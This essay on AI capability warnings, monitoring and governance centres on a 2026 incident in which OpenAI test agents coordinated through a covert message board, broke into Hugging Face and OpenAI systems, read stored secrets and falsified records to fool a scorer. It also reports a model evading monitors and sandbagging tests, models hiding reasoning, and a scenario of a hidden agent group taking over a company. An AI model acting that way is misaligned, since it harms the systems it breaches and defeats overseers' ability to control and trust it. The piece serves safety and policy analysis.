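More trials would solve only part of this problem. A larger sample lowers the limit given by the rule of three, but even a million trials of one task could miss an ability that appears only in another. Bengio and colleagues warn that when a red team finds no risks, the risks may still be high, particularly if the team had little time or limited access to the model. Because of such limits, the British government's AI institute will not call any AI system "safe" on the basis of its tests, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

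### Release as a form of monitoring

If tests cannot reproduce real use, developers can learn from real use itself. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million uses. A test with 1,000 trials has a 0.1% chance of catching it, but 10 million uses will produce about ten cases. The public also tries things that no tester would have thought of. Learning from real use works well for faults like the strange words in GPT-3, where a single failure does little damage.

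Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic. A developer that runs its own model could track which requests come closest to producing a harmful answer, then forecast how much longer the service could run at low risk. The data would also be more realistic, because the requests would come from actual users.

However, the developer learns of a harmful use only if somebody notices and reports it. If users report one case in a hundred, an average of about a hundred cases will happen before the developer hears of one. That may be acceptable for rude answers or faulty code, but it is not acceptable for successful help with a biological weapon.

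Releasing a model in stages reduces the number of people who can misuse it at first, but rare abilities may still appear only in later stages. If an ability has not appeared in N uses, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to about 3/N. The next stage could therefore produce about three cases if it is as large as all previous use combined, and about thirty if it is ten times as large, however small the first group was.

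Three cases are acceptable for most faults, but even one may be too many if the ability could cause a catastrophe. Before releasing a model, developers need strong evidence about such abilities from testers who are more capable than the likely attackers, because the first use that reveals the ability could be an attack.

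## Does a warning leave time to act, and do people act on it?

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late or if nobody acts on it. In 2026, OpenAI added safeguards to one model within weeks of discovering how dangerous it might be. But the company also overlooked warning signs for more than a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How much time a warning gives

Developers usually set their alarm below the level of ability they consider dangerous. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that the dangerous level is m times the alarm level. After t months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), and it becomes dangerous when that factor equals m. Solving for t, and subtracting the time people take to notice that a model has passed the alarm level, gives

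warning time = d × log₂(m) − delay in detection

AISI first estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later every 4.7 months. These estimates are a rough guide to d. If the dangerous level is four times the alarm level, a doubling time of 8 months gives 16 months' warning, and one of 4 months gives 8 months' warning.

A sudden jump in capability or a better scaffold shortens the warning time. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend. The table shows how a jump of that size, a scaffold that doubles a model's ability, and a three-month gap between tests would affect the warning time.

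| With a fourfold margin | Ability doubles every 8 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, noticed at once | 16 months | 8 months |
| Three months pass before anyone tests | 13 months | 5 months |
| A new scaffold doubles ability | 8 months | 4 months |
| A model jumps 7 months ahead of the trend | 9 months | 1 month |
| Both the scaffold and the jump | 1 month | None |

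These figures are illustrative and shouldn't be read as a forecast, because nobody knows whether danger grows at the same rate as task length, and Epoch AI measured the 7-month jump on a different scale. Progress can also speed up after the warning. If the first doubling takes 8 months and the second takes 4, people have 12 months to act instead of the expected 16.

The formula also shows how large a margin a slow response needs. Suppose legislators need two years to pass a law and put it into effect. If ability doubles every 8 months, the alarm must go off at one eighth of the dangerous level, and if it doubles every 4 months, at one sixty-fourth. In the faster case, if the danger began with attacks that take an expert 64 hours, legislators would have to start work when models could manage only one-hour tasks. Few people would see a reason to act at that point, and a rule that restricted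 models so early would be close to advance restraint.

Companies can respond much faster than that. OpenAI strengthened the protections on its Astra model and released it in less than a month, while AISI needed five months to build its hardest test network. Laws take longer still. California has passed the first American law on developers of the most advanced models, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the compliance dates of the state's various AI laws between January 2026 and 2028.

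Finding a dangerous ability in a private model also gives everyone else some notice, because open-weight models usually take longer to reach the same level. Anthropic expected models as skilled as Mythos Preview to become common within 6 to 12 months. A company can protect its own product in a few weeks, but hospitals, banks and software maintainers have to be ready by the time anyone can run such a model without safeguards. If an open-weight model reaches that level in 6 months and these defenders need two years, they will be exposed for 18 months.

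### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

All this assumes that somebody recognises the warning. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately and without internet access. Some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

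OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

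Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents could produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

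Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
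| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the tests continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an investigation; it later rebuilds the server, which wipes the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
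| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts an OpenAI investigation, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in, and two weeks after the June alert. Stopping a test takes minutes, so that was plenty of time. But the people who saw the early signs either did not understand them or did not pass them on. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, and their team cleared it by accident while repairing the server. They then restarted the tests. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

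OpenAI also had a monitoring tool that might have caught the agents. The tool used other models to read the chains of thought of many systems in training and most of the company's internal coding agents, but OpenAI did not use it in these tests. The company estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even so, a day's warning would have been enough if the person on call had been willing to stop the test.

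The investigators could not check everything. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents often made mistakes. About 7% of the records they examined contained entries falsified by the agents being scored, although every case they saw was small. The agents being scored were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but human investigators have to rely on the same records.

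Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a conflict of interest that any invited inspector will have. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Surprising ability and surprising conduct

OpenAI was running the test to measure the agents' skill at hacking, and it had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as a "High" cybersecurity risk, so that skill was not much of a surprise. But hundreds of agents abandoned their assigned tasks, organised themselves and attacked an unrelated company, which OpenAI had not expected. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined in. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A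 few agents refused to take part.

The agents also gained new abilities by sharing what they learned, dividing up the work and sometimes risking failure on their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators think the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar skill could have reached. In effect, the agents had built their own scaffold. OpenAI thought it was testing agents working separately, and such a test would have underestimated what they could do together.

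OpenAI could have anticipated some of this. When it later examined the research model's training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one training run. The model had sometimes received a high reward for succeeding this way, which probably reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. Both trends were in the company's records before the attack, but nobody had measured them.

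A model's behavior is harder to fit into a warning formula than its abilities, because behavior can change greatly with the model's training or environment. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

A more capable model can also behave better than a weaker one. After the attack, OpenAI built a test with impossible tasks and tempting targets nearby. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of trials, while the more capable Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had already studied, so the result is better evidence that Astra won't repeat that behaviour than that it won't misbehave in a new way.

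An if-then commitment based only on a model's abilities would have missed much of the danger, because OpenAI had rated the public model involved below its highest risk level and the research model was not for sale. The most useful warning came from the agents' behavior.

### Why people disagree about how serious it was

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay that before she saw the records, she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers. She concluded that the incident was far more severe than any earlier misbehaviour that developers had made public.

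Cotra's main reason was how quickly the misbehaviour had grown. Six months earlier, a typical case was one agent altering a test or opening an answer file. In this case, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to defeat the scoring system and cover their tracks. She judged that this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

Cotra expected that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group might weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models. It could then gradually gain control of the company as more of the company's work was handed to AI, though she did not predict a takeover within the six months. Cotra was not sure there would be another warning as clear as this one, because these agents had made little effort to hide from people and later ones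 might make more.

Her argument depends on a trend drawn from very few cases and on several further steps that nobody has observed. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and the evidence doesn't show that they were seeking lasting power. Her point about concealment is stronger, since the agents had researched ways to falsify their records and could have used those methods against human investigators.

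Others see a more ordinary failure. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring, fairly cautiously, what it could do. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Meta's case fits that view, since the company blamed a testing contractor's faulty settings after a Meta model broke into an outside system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

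*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, takes the opposite view and argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly a matter of ordinary engineering. OpenAI's own explanation falls between the two. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin both that the company's controls had been inadequate and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

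The security experts can explain how the agents got out, but not why so many of them joined an attack. Better isolation would have prevented this break-in, but it would not have made the agents less inclined to attempt another. The ordinary explanation also gives defenders of monitoring little reassurance, because if basic precautions would have been enough, one of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to take them while testing models it knew were skilled at hacking.

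### What OpenAI's rules required for Astra

In August, OpenAI faced a warning about a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for the risk.

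On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI chose to tell it.

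On 18 August, OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model to the public on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first announcement.

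Whether this was the halt that the framework required depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, but the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified its standards, and OpenAI introduced stricter ones on the day it announced the warning. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI itself decided whether its safeguards met that requirement, and it was already rewriting the framework at the time.

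Some critics thought the warning should have come earlier. In July, several policy experts told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have already reached the Critical level. The models had worked for days without human direction and exploited several previously unknown flaws. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the flaws might not count as covering "all severity levels". OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard.

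The delay did change how OpenAI works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automated monitors watch every run and alert staff to the most serious problems. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, whereas in June the staff on call had needed a reason to stop the test.

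This monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that uses computing power this way falls slightly behind a rival that does not, so voluntary monitoring may not last under competition. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although Anthropic had found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

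Astra became safer in some ways but harder to monitor. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI had responded to a monitoring failure by relying more on monitoring, while its models were getting better at avoiding it.

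### Public reports of misbehaviour

OpenAI did not always tell the public when its agents misbehaved. On 4 September, a group of researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company also promised to publish rules for reporting such cases.

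Those rules came out on 16 September, the same day OpenAI disclosed the six incidents. One dated from the previous October, so the public learned of it about eleven months later. Any employee can now report a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six working days and those that need a short investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially ones involving other companies, can take longer.

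If OpenAI keeps to these times, outsiders will learn about small failures much earlier. A report within six working days would have let them know about the unauthorised internet access in early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the company still decides what counts as an incident and how complicated it is. Employees whose managers overrule them can appeal only to more senior managers.

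### How governments responded

No government set a binding limit on AI development in response to the July attack. Fifteen American states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama sent a subpoena. Some members of Congress worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence.

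California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and for misleading the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta described it as one of 80 known incidents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI company had found the same problem and that the state was singling it out.

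No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations. If he wins, the ruling could give companies a financial reason to act on early signs. But he filed the suit four months after the attack, long enough for ability to double once at the faster rate in the table, and a court will need more time to decide the case.

President Donald Trump's position on AI risk and regulation kept changing. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October, he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. A month later, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of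 robust regulation". These statements suggest that the president now takes the risk more seriously, but a company could not tell from them what the government will require.

In September, the American government also announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

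The incident channel could matter most for warning time because one government could use it to alert the other within hours. However, a government can pass on only what it knows, and the American government knew of the danger from Astra because OpenAI volunteered the information.

The companies responded faster and more concretely than the governments. OpenAI changed its security, monitoring and reporting within about two months of the attack. But those changes are easier to reverse than the governments', because OpenAI made most of them voluntarily and can rewrite its own rules.

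### Who can see the strongest models

Outsiders may soon have less information to judge from. On 24 November, after speaking to more than two dozen people, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries: reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for rewards, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some sources described tests in which the models were difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

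Anonymous accounts are hard to check, and the employees disagreed. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. But neither company disputed in its published reply that it had stronger models in private. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

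Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing the models and make it harder for other developers to copy their abilities. It would also remove several ways for outsiders to detect danger. Independent researchers could not test the models, millions of users could not discover hidden abilities by accident, and public benchmarks would cover only weaker systems.

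A model kept private can still affect people outside the company. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules on reporting incidents may not apply to it.

People inside a company can have much more warning time than people outside it. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the public didn't learn of this until late August. If ability doubles every 4 months, an alarm with a fourfold margin gives 8 months of warning, and a three-month delay leaves outsiders with 5. A jump in ability equal to 7 months of progress would then leave the company with one month and outsiders with none.

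Information can also get out through a model's results. Daily Sabah mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented with the help of a private Claude model. Outsiders could tell from the proof that a far more capable model existed, but not whether it tries to deceive its monitors. To learn that, they need access to its behaviour during training and testing, or they have to rely on employees who are willing to talk. After the Axios report, Casar said the public deserved to hear from those employees directly. Senator Brian Schatz thought it indefensible for Congress to wait until the following year.
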